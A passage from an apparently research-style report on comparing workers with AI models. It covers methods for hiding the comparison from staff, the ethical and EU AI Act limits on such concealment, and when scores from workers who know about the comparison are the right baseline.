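| An amnesty for people who used AI | No direct test, but only 11 of 31 almost certain users on Prolific admitted it when asked |
| A sham AI or placeholder | Two experiments used a sham, but neither included a group that heard nothing about AI |
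| Hiding the source of work from judges | Worked for brain scans of newborns, but was imperfect in GDPval |
| Changing what people know about an AI | Randomized for an AI colleague and an AI opponent in an auction, but not for an AI rival at work |
| Restricted laptops, separate schedules and phased rollouts | Suggestions from practitioners, without a test of their effect on δ |

### Ethical and legal limits on concealment

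Participants normally have a right to know what they are agreeing to. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends telling them about any AI involvement and how researchers will process their data. If a study uses deception, an ethics board should approve it and the researchers should explain it to participants afterwards. Not mentioning the AI is less serious than lying about it, but it still conflicts with the recommendation to disclose AI involvement, so researchers would have to justify it to the board.

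Concealment is harder to justify with employees, because they can't easily walk away and the result could affect their jobs. An employer could ask staff in advance to accept an evaluation at some unspecified time in the coming year and promise to tell them about it afterwards. That gives them a choice, but some will refuse, and the others will know that a test is coming. They should at least find it hard to keep up an unusual effort for a whole year. Once staff learn about one hidden trial, they are likely to suspect the next.

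Hospitals can often run silent trials with little formality. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS trust where managers could approve a silent trial as a service evaluation because it did not change patients' care. In the United States, such studies typically qualify for a faster ethics review, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, though the ethics board must also decide whether the software counts as a medical device.

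*Transforming sepsis management* warns that silent deployment complicates informed consent, because the AI may produce useful predictions that clinicians never see. In Kelly and colleagues' archived data, the AI flagged a quarter of the cancers that emerged between screening visits. In a live silent trial, readers would not see similar warnings, although these would be mixed in with many false alarms. Reviewing the AI's warnings soon after the readers have recorded their decisions could catch some of these cancers without changing the human baseline.

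European law will also limit what employers can hide. Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace. High-risk systems include those intended to monitor or evaluate employees' performance. A model is not high-risk just because it does the same tasks as the staff, but a system that scores the staff's work for the comparison might be.

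The duty to inform workers does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the EU AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The obligations for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* states that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include this duty.

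The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Under Articles 60 and 61, companies that test high-risk systems in real-world conditions generally need informed consent from participants, who must be told what the test is for. The Omnibus extended this route for real-world testing to systems in regulated products, including many medical devices.

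It is debatable whether these rules protect staff whose work serves only as a comparison. If they do, an employer can't keep those staff completely unaware. Data protection law also applies and may require the employer to tell staff how it uses records of their work, and national law may require it to consult their representatives. A general notice that the employer is evaluating AI might satisfy some of these duties without revealing which cases or dates the comparison covers, but staff would still learn that there is an AI.

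### When the aware worker is the right reference

The unperturbed reference requires only that workers don't know about the comparison. They can still know about AI, and by now almost everyone has heard that it might do their job. If staff work differently today because AI is part of ordinary life, that difference is part of H. A silent trial run this year would capture it, but records from 2015 would not.

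The objection is right when people in the setting the study is meant to predict will also know about the AI. A screening programme that uses an AI as its first reader would probably tell its second readers so. The 19.1 per cent correction rate that Sossavi and colleagues found among radiologists who knew about the AI is therefore a better guide to such a programme than the 13.6 per cent among those who did not. Some experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed faced a similar choice in uplift studies, where researchers can treat users' expectations as a source of bias or as part of how people really use AI.

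The score staff reach when they know they are being compared with a model is the wrong reference if the awareness effect will disappear after the test. Suppose staff normally score 65, a model scores 68, and the staff reach 70 during a month when they know about the comparison. The firm keeps the staff because they did better, but their scores drift back to 65, below the model's 68. If the firm instead planned to keep running the model beside its staff and publish both scores every week, 70 might be the right figure, provided the staff could keep it up. The laboratory contests ended too soon to show whether people can.
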